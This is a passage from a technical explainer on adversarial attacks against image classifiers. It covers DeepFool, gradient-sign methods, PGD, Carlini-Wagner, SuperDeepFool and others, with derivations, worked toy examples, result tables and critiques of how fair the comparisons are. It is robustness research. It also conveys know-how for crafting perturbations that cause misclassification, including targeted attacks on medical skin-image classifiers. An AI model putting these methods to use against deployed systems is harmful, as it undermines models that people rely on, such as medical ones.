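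| Mucus | 2.0 | (4, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Muscle | 2.4 | (3, 3) | 0.57 | 0.40 |

"Debris" has the second-highest score, but its boundary is the furthest away because the perturbations here hardly affect its gap. DeepFool would choose "mucus" and change the first pixel by 0.5. In the L-infinity norm, the nearest label is "muscle", because its gradient difference is spread over both pixels, and changing both by the same amount counts as no larger a perturbation than changing one.

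The multiclass rule needs one gradient per class at every iteration. This takes little compute for a chest X-ray model with two labels but far more for an ImageNet model with 1,000. By default, CleverHans and *deepfool.py* therefore consider only the ten classes with the highest scores, which in *deepfool.py* include the current class. This shortcut can miss a class with a low score and a steep gradient, making the perturbation larger than necessary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' pseudocode loops over all the classes, but they seem to have taken a shortcut as well. On GoogLeNet, the signed step took them 80 milliseconds and DeepFool 800, which is too little time to compute 1,000 separate gradients per iteration.

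### Other norms

The derivation so far minimises the L2 norm. For a general norm ‖r‖ₚ, Hölder's inequality gives

|w·r| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖r‖ₚ, where q = p/(p − 1).

A perturbation that closes a gap g must satisfy w·r = g, so its norm cannot be less than g/‖w‖_q. DeepFool therefore divides each class's gap by ‖wₖ‖_q to find the nearest class, and then makes the move that achieves the lower bound,

r = (g / ‖w‖_q^q) · |w|^(q−1) · sign(w),

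where the power, the sign and the last product apply to each pixel separately. Setting p = 2 gives back the earlier formula. For the L-infinity norm q is 1, and the move becomes

r = (g / ‖w‖₁) · sign(w),

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of w's entries. Every pixel with a nonzero gradient changes by the same amount, as in the fast gradient sign method, but the formula sets the amount. Polyak and Tremba derive the same moves for a single equation, and add the case p = 1, in which only the pixel with the steepest gradient changes.

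With two classes, L-infinity DeepFool is therefore a series of signed steps, each with its own automatically chosen ε. The fast gradient sign method uses the gradient of the loss, which with two classes is a negative multiple of the gradient of the lead that DeepFool uses. Increasing the loss and reducing the lead therefore take the same signs. On the ellipse, the first step from (2, 2) reduces each coordinate by 16/(4 + 16) = 0.8 and leads to (1.2, 1.2). The next steps are 0.267, 0.038 and 0.001, for a total of 1.106, which is also the smallest ε for which a single signed step from (2, 2) reaches the boundary.

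| Perturbation from (2, 2) | End point | L2 norm | L-infinity norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 DeepFool, before the overshoot | (1.569, 0.620) | 1.446 | 1.380 |
| True L2 minimum | (1.386, 0.721) | 1.419 | 1.279 |
| Smallest sufficient signed step, and L-infinity DeepFool | (0.894, 0.894) | 1.564 | 1.106 |

The signed step is 10% longer than the L2 minimum but is optimal in the L-infinity norm, because any change smaller in that norm would leave both coordinates above 0.894 and f positive. L-infinity DeepFool finds the optimum here because both entries of the gradient keep their signs up to the boundary. In a deep network, some signs change along the way, so the total perturbation is not a single signed step and may not be the smallest possible.

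### The 2015 experiments

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with the fast gradient sign method and the L-BFGS attack on six networks. Two of the networks classified MNIST digits, two classified CIFAR-10 photographs, and two, CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, were pre-trained on ImageNet. LeNet is a small convolutional network, FC500-150-10 is fully connected, and NIN ("network in network") is a deeper convolutional network. The sizes below are averages of the perturbation's L2 norm divided by the image's L2 norm.

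| Network | Test error | DeepFool | Signed step | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 1% | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| FC500-150-10 (MNIST) | 1.7% | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| NIN (CIFAR-10) | 11.5% | 0.023 | 0.12 | 0.024 |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 22.6% | 0.030 | 0.13 | 0.039 |
| CaffeNet (ImageNet) | 42.6% | 0.0027 | 0.035 | not reported |
| GoogLeNet (ImageNet) | 31.3% | 0.0019 | 0.047 | not reported |

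They also measured the time to compute one adversarial example. They ran the ImageNet tests on a GPU and the others on a 2015 laptop without GPU support, so times are comparable only within a row.

| Network | DeepFool | Signed step | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 110 ms | 20 ms | over 4 s |
| FC500-150-10 (MNIST) | 50 ms | 10 ms | over 2 s |
| NIN (CIFAR-10) | 1,100 ms | 180 ms | over 50 s |
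| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 220 ms | 50 ms | over 7 s |
| CaffeNet (ImageNet) | 510 ms | 50 ms | not reported |
| GoogLeNet (ImageNet) | 800 ms | 80 ms | not reported |

DeepFool was at least 30 times faster than L-BFGS on all four networks, but its perturbations were only 4% to 23% smaller. The fast gradient sign method was four to ten times faster than DeepFool, but its perturbations were about 4 to 5 times as large on the small images, 13 times as large on CaffeNet and 25 times as large on GoogLeNet.

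The ImageNet figures are very small. If an image's pixel values have a root mean square of 0.5, a relative size of 0.0019 is a root mean square change of about a quarter of one grey level out of 255. At least three quarters of the pixel values would then change by less than half a level, and saving the result as an ordinary 8-bit image would round them to their original values. The algorithm has no rounding step, so the figure is a better measure of the distance to the boundary than of the change an attacker could save in a file. The signed step, with a relative size of 0.047, would change the same image by about six levels, which would survive rounding.

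Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues repeated the comparison in the L-infinity norm on the four smaller networks, using the L-infinity version of DeepFool. Here the relative size is the largest pixel change divided by the largest pixel value in the image.

| Network | DeepFool | Signed step | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 0.10 | 0.26 | 2.6 |
| FC500-150-10 (MNIST) | 0.04 | 0.11 | 2.8 |
| NIN (CIFAR-10) | 0.008 | 0.024 | 3.0 |
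| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 0.015 | 0.028 | 1.9 |

They write that their conclusions remain unchanged in this norm. DeepFool is indeed still ahead, but its lead is only about two- to threefold.

### Was the comparison fair?

The signed step needs an ε. With no general rule for choosing one, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used the smallest value that made each network misclassify 90% of the images. They applied that ε to every image, however close it was to the boundary, whereas DeepFool stopped on each image once its predicted label changed.

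This difference would favour DeepFool even if the signed step were a perfect attack. The smallest perturbations for the five images in the first section had norms of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.5. A perfect minimum-norm attack would average 0.64 on these images, while a perfect attack with a single budget would need 0.9 to change four of the five labels and 1.5 to change them all. If distances to the boundary followed an exponential distribution, the budget that reaches 90% of the images would be 2.3 times the average distance. The real distributions may differ, but the protocol alone could account for much of the gap in the L-infinity table.

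The 90% target could matter even more on ImageNet. In Kurakin and colleagues' test of Inception v3, accuracy halved at an ε of 2/255 and then stayed roughly level up to 32/255, so reaching 90% errors required an ε more than 16 times as large. If GoogLeNet behaves at all similarly, a target of 60% or 70% would have made the signed step look much better. A target much above 90% may have been impossible for some networks, because on some datasets the signed step never reached 100% errors at any ε. This failure to reach high error rates is a real weakness of the method, but average perturbation size is a poor way to show it.

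However, the signed step may have had an easier target than DeepFool. CaffeNet misclassifies 42.6% of unaltered images. If the 90% includes those, the signed step had to change the labels of only about 83% of the images CaffeNet had classified correctly. DeepFool had to change the original label on every image, including the misclassified ones. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, points out that moving a misclassified image across the nearest boundary might correct the error.

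The choice of norm also affects the main comparison, which used the L2 norm. The signed step does not minimise this norm, and Carlini and Wagner stress that it was designed for speed rather than to find the closest possible adversarial example. For a linear classifier with weights w on n pixels, the smallest signed step that changes the label is √n‖w‖₂/‖w‖₁ times as long as the L2 minimum. This ratio is 1 if all the weights have the same magnitude and about 1.25 if they follow a normal distribution. It reaches about 3 if a tenth of the pixels carry nearly all the weight, because the signed step still changes the other nine tenths by the full ε. On MNIST, the black background that fills most of each image also makes the relative size of the perturbation larger. The signed step changes the background too, and the perturbation's norm is divided by the image's norm, which is small. This helps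 to explain why the average perturbation in the first row of the table has as large a norm as the digit itself.

Brendel and colleagues later ran a fairer test, in which they searched for the smallest sufficient ε for the fast gradient sign method on each image. They used 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 250 from ImageNet. Their published medians are squared, so the table gives the square roots, which scale linearly with perturbation size.

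| Network | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign method | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network | 0.066 | 0.205 | 3.1 |
| CIFAR-10 network | 0.0024 | 0.0050 | 2.1 |
| VGG-19 (ImageNet) | 0.00044 | 0.0010 | 2.3 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 0.00027 | 0.0010 | 3.7 |
| Inception-v3 (ImageNet) | 0.00023 | 0.00098 | 4.3 |

DeepFool is still clearly better, but by a factor of 2 to 4, far less than 25. The two sets of ratios are not strictly comparable, because the networks differ and a median is less sensitive than a mean to a few images that are hard to attack. The formula in Brendel and colleagues' paper also omits the sign function, although they call the attack by its usual name. The test still uses the L2 norm, so some of the remaining gap reflects the norm rather than the quality of the search. A factor of 2 to 4 is a better estimate of what DeepFool gains over a well-tuned single step than the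 2015 ImageNet figures.

Zhang and colleagues consider the two attacks similar because both replace the true boundary with a linear approximation and can therefore end up far from the optimum. DeepFool has the advantage of recomputing the approximation at each step. Software has since made the attacks easier to compare directly. *Foolbox* (2017), a Python library of attacks, provides separate DeepFool attacks for the L2 and L-infinity norms, and an iterative gradient sign attack that adjusts its step size to find the smallest perturbation.

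### Training on the perturbed images

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tested whether training on DeepFool's adversarial examples makes a network more robust. They trained each of the four MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks for five more epochs, or passes through the training set, at half the previous learning rate. They did this three times, using only images perturbed by DeepFool, only images perturbed by signed steps, and, as a control, the original images. They measured robustness as the average relative size of the perturbations that DeepFool needed.

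Training on DeepFool's examples raised this distance by 50% on the MNIST networks and by about 40% on NIN, and a single extra epoch was enough for a significant gain. Training on fast gradient sign examples sometimes lowered it. The two kinds of training also had opposite effects on ordinary test error.

| Network | Unperturbed images | DeepFool examples | Signed-step examples |
|---|---|---|---|
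| LeNet (MNIST) | 1% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| FC500-150-10 (MNIST) | 1.7% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| NIN (CIFAR-10) | 11.5% | 11.2% | 21.2% |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 22.6% | 20.0% | 28.6% |

They attribute this to the signed steps being too large. A big enough perturbation can change what a digit looks like, and training on it then teaches the network a wrong label. They illustrate this with a "1" that DeepFool's perturbation makes the network classify as a "7". As they magnify the perturbation, the digit starts to look like a 7 to a person too. To test this explanation, they multiplied DeepFool's perturbations by 2 and by 3 before training, and the networks became less robust as the multiplier grew. The direction of the perturbations was the same in each case, so their size must be at least part of the cause. A smaller ε than the one chosen to cause 90% errors might therefore have avoided the harm.

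Goodfellow and colleagues had found the opposite on MNIST, where adversarial training with signed steps reduced test error on unperturbed images from 0.94% to 0.84%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the training procedure. Goodfellow's team used a modified loss function throughout training, whereas Moosavi-Dezfooli's team continued training on perturbed images alone.

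The gains in robustness are less reliable than the test errors, because DeepFool both generated the training examples and measured the result. An independent attack would have been a better check, since this training could produce a network that resists DeepFool and little else, like the single-step training that Tramèr and colleagues examined. DeepFool also relies on local gradients, so training on its examples could in principle make those gradients less useful for finding the decision boundary without moving the boundary as far as the measurements suggest.

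Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed how much the choice of attack can matter for such measurements. They trained NIN on signed-step examples again, with the learning rate cut by 90%, and tracked its robustness with both attacks. Measured with DeepFool, the network became less robust in the first extra epoch. The fast gradient sign method did not detect this loss and overestimated the effect of the training.

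## From 2016: attacks that find smaller perturbations than DeepFool

The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient once and steps to the edge of its perturbation budget, even if the gradient changes along the way. DeepFool recomputes the gradient at each step, but it can reach a part of the decision boundary that isn't the closest. Some later attacks address the first problem by repeating the signed step within a fixed budget. Others address the second by searching for the smallest perturbation, usually with far more computation than DeepFool needs.

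### Repeating the signed step

In July 2016, Kurakin and colleagues extended the fast gradient sign method into the basic iterative method, which takes many small signed steps and computes a new gradient after each:

x₀ = x, xₙ₊₁ = clip(xₙ + α · sign(∇loss(xₙ, y))).

Here α is the step size, and the clipping keeps each pixel value within ε of its original. They set α to one grey level out of 255 and, with ε in grey levels, ran the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε iterations. That gives 10 iterations for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16, enough for a pixel to change by the full ε.

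In the earlier one-pixel example, a change of r raised the loss by 0.5r − 20r², and a single step of 8/255 lowered it by 0.004. The basic iterative method raises the pixel by one grey level (1/255) at a time until it passes the loss's peak at r = 0.0125, then alternates between 3/255 and 4/255. Its tenth and last step ends at 4/255, where the loss is 0.0029 higher than at the start, compared with a maximum possible increase of 0.0031.

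On ImageNet, the iterated method reduced accuracy more than the single-step method when ε was below 48 grey levels, but increasing ε beyond that didn't make it more effective. Many of the errors were trivial, such as confusing two breeds of sled dog, so Kurakin and colleagues added a targeted version, which moves the image towards the class with the lowest predicted probability. This version made Inception v3 misclassify most images even at fairly small values of ε.

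### Projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, pointed out that this procedure is essentially projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard way to optimise a function under a constraint. They write the update as

xₙ₊₁ = Π(xₙ + α · sign(∇loss(xₙ, y))),

where Π is the projection, which replaces a point outside the budget with the nearest point inside it. For the L-infinity norm the projection is just clipping, so the update is the same as before. The difference in practice is that PGD starts from a random point within the budget, and the user can run it from many such points and keep the best result. A random start also helps against networks like the one that Tramèr and colleagues examined, where the gradient at the original image was misleading.

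The loss has many local maxima, so PGD could easily get stuck at a poor one. To test this, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. They found that the runs ended at points about as far apart as random points within the perturbation budget, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. They conjecture that no attack based only on gradients will do much better than PGD, though they acknowledge that their search can't rule out isolated higher maxima.

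They then attacked two networks that they had adversarially trained with PGD. The table shows robust accuracy.

| Attack | Gradients per image | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Signed step | 1 | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 7 | not reported | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 20 | not reported | 45.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% | not reported |
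| PGD, 100 steps from each of 20 starts | 2,000 | 89.3% | not reported |

On the CIFAR-10 network, testing with the single signed step overestimates robust accuracy by at least 10 percentage points. On an ordinary MNIST network, that step alone reduced accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%, so extra steps could have lowered it little further. The choice between the two attacks therefore matters most when someone claims that a network is robust.

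Like the single signed step, PGD doesn't look for the smallest perturbation.

### Carlini and Wagner's penalty

Carlini and Wagner, who released their attack in August 2016, returned to the approach of the L-BFGS attack, which adds a penalty for the wrong label to the size of the perturbation. For a target class t, their L2 attack solves

minimise ‖r‖₂² + c · max(gap(x + r), 0),

where the gap is the highest score among the other classes minus the score of t, before softmax. Once t has the highest score, the penalty is zero and only the size of the perturbation is left to reduce.

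Of the seven penalties tried, the best gave perturbations about a third as large as the worst. Cross-entropy, the loss that earlier attacks had mostly used, did badly. Its gradient was around 2⁻²⁰ near the original image but around 2⁻¹ near the adversarial example. A weight c large enough to start the search moving away from the original image is therefore about a million times too large later, when the search should be balancing the label against the distance. Scores before softmax change almost linearly between an image and its adversarial example, so a single c can work along the whole path.

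The ellipse from the previous section shows the effect of c. With the lead x² + 4y² − 4 as the gap and (2, 2) as the starting point, c = 0.3 gives a minimum at (1.538, 0.909), which is still outside the ellipse. For any c above about 0.443, the minimum is the closest point of the ellipse, (1.386, 0.721), at a distance of 1.419, compared with 1.446 for DeepFool. In a deep network a large c is riskier, because the first steps follow the steepest decrease in the gap and the search can settle on a poor solution. Carlini and Wagner therefore use binary search to find the smallest c for which the attack changes the label.

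They also keep pixel values valid without clipping. They write each value of the altered image as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and optimise w instead of the pixel. This lets them use Adam, an optimiser that carries momentum from one step to the next and can work poorly when its results are clipped.

The attack takes a lot of computation. The tests that compared penalties used 20 values of c and 10,000 Adam steps for each, or 200,000 gradients for one image and one target. Much of this was a precaution, because Adam came within 5% of its best result in the first 1,000 steps 92% of the time.

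The extra computation was worthwhile for testing defences. Defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened output probabilities of another network, had reduced the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded against it on every image. To make sure the result could be saved as an ordinary image, they rounded each pixel value to a whole grey level and, if rounding weakened the attack, changed values one at a time until it worked again.

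### Adjusting the length directly

*Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) introduced an attack called DDN that needs no c. It keeps a current length ε for the perturbation and repeats three operations:

1. Add a step along the gradient of the loss to r.
2. Multiply ε by 1 − γ if the current image already has a wrong label, and by 1 + γ if it doesn't.
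3. Rescale r to have length ε.

In DDN, the gradient affects only the direction of the perturbation r, and the label affects only its length. DDN adjusts the length during a single run, so it doesn't need to repeat the optimisation for different penalties. On MNIST, it came within 5% of the norm that Carlini and Wagner's attack found, using 100 iterations instead of 54,007.

*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) extended this idea to other norms, including L-infinity, in an attack called FMN. After each gradient step, FMN projects the perturbation back to within a radius ε. The radius shrinks after a success and grows after a failure, by 5% at first and by gradually less after that. Suppose that, on the ellipse, FMN has already found the best direction and starts with a radius of 1.5. The first two attempts succeed, so the radius falls to 1.425 and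 then 1.354. That is below the minimum of 1.419, so the next attempt fails and the radius rises to 1.421. As the adjustments get smaller, the radius settles near the minimum, and the attack returns the smallest successful perturbation it has found.

FMN also follows DeepFool in estimating the distance to the boundary from the score gap and its gradient. It uses this estimate to set the radius until its first success. The 2021 paper reports that FMN takes as little as a third of the time per query that competing attacks take. It finds smaller perturbations than other attacks only in norms that favour changing few pixels or a small total change, and matches them in the L2 and L-infinity norms.

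### Remembering the original image

*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) introduced FAB, an attack that, unlike DeepFool, uses the original image at every step. Like DeepFool, FAB replaces the boundary with a linear approximation at each iteration, but it projects both the current point and the original image onto that approximation. The next point is a weighted average of the two projections, which keeps it closer to the original than a DeepFool step would. When the label changes, FAB moves the point part of the way back towards the original and continues, whereas DeepFool stops.

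FAB works in the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms, where L1 is the sum of the absolute changes. Its paper reports smaller perturbations on average than earlier attacks, even with limited computation. Each iteration can still require a lot of computation because FAB has to compare classes. In one test on ten digit classes, 1,000 iterations required computing 10,000 gradients.

ALMA, from *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020), uses a penalty like Carlini and Wagner's but adjusts the penalty's weight at every iteration. This avoids a separate search over c and allows other measures of distance, including some designed to match human perception.

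### SuperDeepFool: two tests of DeepFool's answer

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues instead looked for flaws in DeepFool's perturbations. The smallest perturbation must end on the decision boundary and be perpendicular to it there, and both properties are easy to check.

To check whether DeepFool's perturbations end exactly on the boundary, they shrank the perturbations gradually and counted how many still changed the label. A perturbation that ends on the boundary should stop changing the label almost as soon as it shrinks. On a ResNet-18, a widely used deep network, trained on CIFAR-10, most of the perturbations still changed the label until they had lost about a tenth of their length. DeepFool was evidently going well past the boundary, by more than its deliberate 2% overshoot.

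For the second check, they measured the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the gradient at the perturbed image. That gradient is perpendicular to the boundary, so a cosine of 1 is ideal. All three networks below classify CIFAR-10 images.

| Attack | LeNet | ResNet-18 | Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

A cosine of 0.89, for LeNet, corresponds to an angle of 27 degrees from the boundary's normal. The ResNet-18's 0.14 corresponds to 82 degrees, so DeepFool's perturbations run almost parallel to the boundary where they meet it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used small networks like LeNet in 2015, which may be why the problem was not obvious then.

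If the boundary were flat, the distance to it would be the length of the perturbation times this cosine, and DeepFool's perturbation on the Wide ResNet would be nearly five times too long. The measured gap is smaller. DeepFool's median perturbation on that network was 0.26, about three times SuperDeepFool's 0.09. The boundary is probably curved, though SuperDeepFool's own cosine of 0.80 suggests that it may not have found the minimum either.

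### The projection step

SuperDeepFool first runs DeepFool until the label changes. It then computes the gradient w at the end point, using the difference between the new class's gradient and the original class's, and keeps only the part of the perturbation that is parallel to w:

r ← (r · w / ‖w‖₂²) w.

The reasoning is the same as in DeepFool's formula for a linear classifier, but w is computed at the boundary instead of at the starting image. Because the boundary is curved, the shortened perturbation may no longer change the label. In that case, the attack runs DeepFool again from the new point and repeats the projection.

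On the ellipse, DeepFool ended at (1.569, 0.620), where the gradient is (3.14, 4.96). The projection shortens the perturbation from 1.446 to 1.396 and moves the point to (1.253, 0.820), slightly outside the ellipse. A second DeepFool run returns the point to the boundary with a small correction, which makes the perturbation's length 1.433. Further rounds bring the end point closer to the best one, landing on alternate sides of it.

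| DeepFool run | End point | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.569, 0.620) | 1.446 |
| 2 | (1.240, 0.785) | 1.433 |
| 3 | (1.475, 0.675) | 1.425 |
| 4 | (1.319, 0.752) | 1.422 |
| Closest point | (1.386, 0.721) | 1.419 |

The published loop stops when a projected point has the new label. On the ellipse, that never happens in exact arithmetic because each projection lands on a tangent line outside the ellipse. An implementation would therefore need to limit the number of rounds. A final line search shortens the perturbation to remove any excess beyond the boundary.

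Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove that repeating the projection alone either makes the perturbation perpendicular to the boundary or shrinks it to zero, which would return the original image. The DeepFool runs prevent this collapse by bringing the point back to the boundary. The team tested several ways of alternating the two steps on a small CIFAR-10 network. Projecting once after each DeepFool move reduced the median perturbation from 0.15 to 0.13. Projecting once after each complete DeepFool run reduced it to 0.10 but increased the number of gradient computations from 14 to 32. They have no proof that the combined algorithm converges.

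### How much smaller are the perturbations?

The main comparison on ImageNet used two versions of ResNet-50, one trained ordinarily and one adversarially. The table gives the median L2 norm and the average number of gradients per image. Every attack succeeded on at least 98.8% of the images.

| Attack | Ordinary: median L2 | Ordinary: gradients | Adversarially trained: median L2 | Adversarially trained: gradients |
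|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.31 | 23 | 1.36 | 34 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.21 | 82,667 | 1.17 | 52,000 |
| DDN | 0.17 | 1,000 | 1.10 | 1,000 |
| FAB | 0.10 | 900 | 0.81 | 900 |
| FMN | 0.10 | 1,000 | 0.82 | 1,000 |
| ALMA | 0.10 | 100 | 0.85 | 100 |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 | 37 | 0.80 | 49 |

On the ordinary network, DeepFool's median perturbation is more than three times the size of SuperDeepFool's, so DeepFool greatly overestimates the distance to the boundary. The best four attacks find perturbations of nearly the same size, and SuperDeepFool's main advantage over the other three is that it needs less computation. On the Wide ResNet for CIFAR-10, SuperDeepFool took 0.48 seconds, FMN 1.42 and Carlini and Wagner's attack 735.

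If the images have 224 by 224 pixels, an L2 norm of 0.09 is a root mean square change of about 0.06 grey levels, and DeepFool's 0.31 is about 0.2. Rounding to whole grey levels would erase most of either change, as with the 2015 ImageNet perturbations. The threefold reduction is therefore useful for measuring robustness but makes little difference when altering a stored image.

The researchers who developed SuperDeepFool, including DeepFool's first author, Moosavi-Dezfooli, ran this comparison and chose the settings for the rival attacks. Those settings can greatly affect the results. For example, it is surprising that Carlini and Wagner's attack used over 80,000 gradients and still found perturbations twice as large as FMN's.

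The figures for DeepFool are not entirely consistent either. Its median is 0.26 in the main comparison on the Wide ResNet, but a separate test of the final line search, on what appears to be the same network, gives 0.19 without the search and 0.16 with it. SuperDeepFool went from 0.10 to 0.09 in that test. A simple line search therefore removes part of the difference between the two attacks, but DeepFool's perturbations remain well over one and a half times as long as SuperDeepFool's.

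### A robust digit classifier

The attacks differed more on an MNIST network trained for robustness with a method called interval bound propagation.

| Attack | Success rate | Median L2 | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 93.4% | 5.31 | 43 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 4.63% | not reported | 90,000 |
| DDN | 99.27% | 1.46 | 1,000 |
| FAB | 99.98% | 3.34 | 10,000 |
| FMN | 89.08% | 1.34 | 1,000 |
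| ALMA | 100% | 1.26 | 1,000 |
| SuperDeepFool | 100% | 1.37 | 52 |

ALMA found the smallest perturbations here, 8% smaller than SuperDeepFool's, but took about 20 times the computation. ALMA and FMN also needed many iterations. With only 100, ALMA's median perturbation rose fourfold and FMN's success rate fell to 67.8%.

DeepFool alone would have made this network seem about four times as robust as it is. Carlini and Wagner's attack takes a lot of computation, but it would have been even more misleading, since it failed on over 95% of the images.

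A weak attack can also distort comparisons between networks. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with and without max-pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small region. Max-pooling raised the median distance from 0.40 to 0.90 when measured with DeepFool, but only from 0.16 to 0.21 with SuperDeepFool. Most of the apparent gain in robustness came from DeepFool doing worse on the network with max-pooling.

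### Training with SuperDeepFool, and its limits

The 2015 study used DeepFool both to train networks and to measure the result. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues avoided using the same attack for both by testing their adversarially trained network with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. They compared their network with an existing one trained on DDN examples.

| Measure on CIFAR-10 | Trained with SuperDeepFool | Trained with DDN |
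|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 90.8% | 89.1% |
| Robust accuracy, L2 limit of 0.5 | 68.1% | 67.5% |
| Robust accuracy, L-infinity limit of 8/255 | 38.1% | 29.6% |

The gain is small in the L2 norm, which both attacks minimise, and much larger in the L-infinity norm. A different team trained the DDN network, so other differences in training could explain some of the gain.

SuperDeepFool is mainly an untargeted L2 attack. An L-infinity version found smaller perturbations than FMN on two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks (medians of 0.019 and 0.027, against 0.024 and 0.035), but its developers describe this work as preliminary. A targeted version succeeded on 98.2% of images. Misleading gradients can defeat SuperDeepFool, as they can other gradient attacks. The developers add that geometric attacks are harder to adapt to a new defence than PGD, where changing the loss is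 often enough.

### Tuning FMN for each network

Default settings can make a good attack look weak. *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization* (2023) kept FMN's rule for the radius but made its loss, optimiser and step-size schedule interchangeable. In *HO-FMN*, Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024) developed this into an automatic search. They ran 32 trials with different settings for each of 12 combinations of these components, using a statistical model of the earlier trials to choose most of the settings.

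Mura and colleagues tested the tuned attack on 12 robust networks, nine for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet, with 1,000 images from each dataset. The best tuned version lowered robust accuracy by 1.9 to 3.9 percentage points compared with the original FMN. On ten of the networks, it also beat the better of two versions of APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, by between 0.1 points (a single image) and 1.4 points. They ran up to three tuned versions on each network, so picking the best gives FMN a slight advantage.

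The benefit over PGD is clearer for anyone who wants results at many budgets. On 128 images, the tuned attack took about 5 seconds to find a minimum perturbation for each one. APGD needed a binary search over ε, which took 18 to 20 seconds and gave a slightly larger median, 0.054 against 0.053. These times exclude tuning, which took about 263 seconds for one combination. Trying all 12 combinations would take nearly an hour, and the user has to repeat it for every new network. The experiments cover only the L-infinity norm.

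### Targeted DeepFool

DeepFool moves an image toward whichever class is nearest, so an attacker can't use it to cause a particular misclassification. Labib, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *Tailoring adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for targeted class manipulation*, replace the nearest class in DeepFool's multiclass formula with a fixed target t. The attack no longer compares all the classes, so each iteration takes less computation when there are many of them. It stops when the network classifies the image as t with at least a set confidence, usually 95%, or after 100 iterations.

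The confidence threshold keeps the attack from stopping at the boundary, where the top two classes have nearly equal scores. On HAM10000, a set of 10,015 dermoscopy images, the average confidence in the wrong label was 53% without a threshold. A threshold of 90% raised it to 95%, but made the perturbations about 25% larger and increased the number of iterations from 6 to 14. On ImageNet, the same threshold made the perturbations about 40% larger.

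With the 95% threshold, the attack reached its target on 97% of ImageNet images for one ResNet-50 and 99% of HAM10000 images for another. On a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, it succeeded 89% of the time, with perturbations about five times as large as on the ImageNet ResNet-50.

Labib and colleagues conclude that their attack outperforms earlier ones, but they took the earlier attacks' results from other papers instead of running the attacks themselves. Those papers often used different networks or images, and the comparison gives no perturbation sizes for Carlini and Wagner's attack. The closest match is the targeted DeepFool attack that Gajjar and colleagues published in 2022. On CIFAR-10 networks trained with defensive distillation, success rose from 77% with Gajjar's attack to 94% with Labib's, and the perturbation fell from 11% to 6.91% of the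 maximum L2 distance.

The perturbation size reported for skin images is probably in the wrong units. The average is 0.01% on HAM10000 and 2.14% on ImageNet, which would make the skin classifier over 200 times easier to attack. The paper's traffic sign results also suggest a unit error, because a perturbation of 0.06% comes with an image similarity score of 0.82, where 1 means identical, while a perturbation of 1.66% for one CIFAR-10 network leaves the score at 0.99. These figures make more sense if the traffic sign value is a fraction, equal to 6%. If the HAM10000 value is also a fraction, the perturbation is about 1%, much closer to the ImageNet result.

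## Accuracy and cost under equal query budgets

Labib and colleagues copied the results for competing attacks from other papers, but results can conflict even when researchers run every attack themselves. In the ImageNet tests by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, DDN's perturbations were 70% longer than FMN's on an ordinary ResNet-50, although both attacks used 1,000 gradients per image. Yet Cinà and colleagues, who built AttackBench to compare attacks on equal terms, rank DDN first on ImageNet in the L2 norm, ahead of FMN.

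Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, explain why attack results are often hard to compare across papers. Papers attack different networks and report different measures, such as the success rate at one ε or the median perturbation size. They use public libraries whose version of an attack may not match the original. They also allow different amounts of computation. Limiting the number of iterations doesn't fix this, because one iteration of DDN takes a forward and a backward pass, while attacks that restart or search for a penalty weight can use many more. DeepFool stops when the label changes, while DDN uses all its iterations. Some implementations return the last image they tried even if an earlier one was better.

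### AutoAttack

The standard test of a defence avoids some of these problems by fixing every setting in advance. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks into AutoAttack. It runs them at a single ε and counts an image as robust only if all four fail:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss, for 100 iterations.
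- APGD with a different loss, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores, for 100 iterations each.
- FAB, aimed at the same nine classes.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the model's scores but no gradients, with 5,000 queries.

APGD starts with a step size of 2ε and checks its progress at preset iterations. It halves the step size and continues from the best image so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving.

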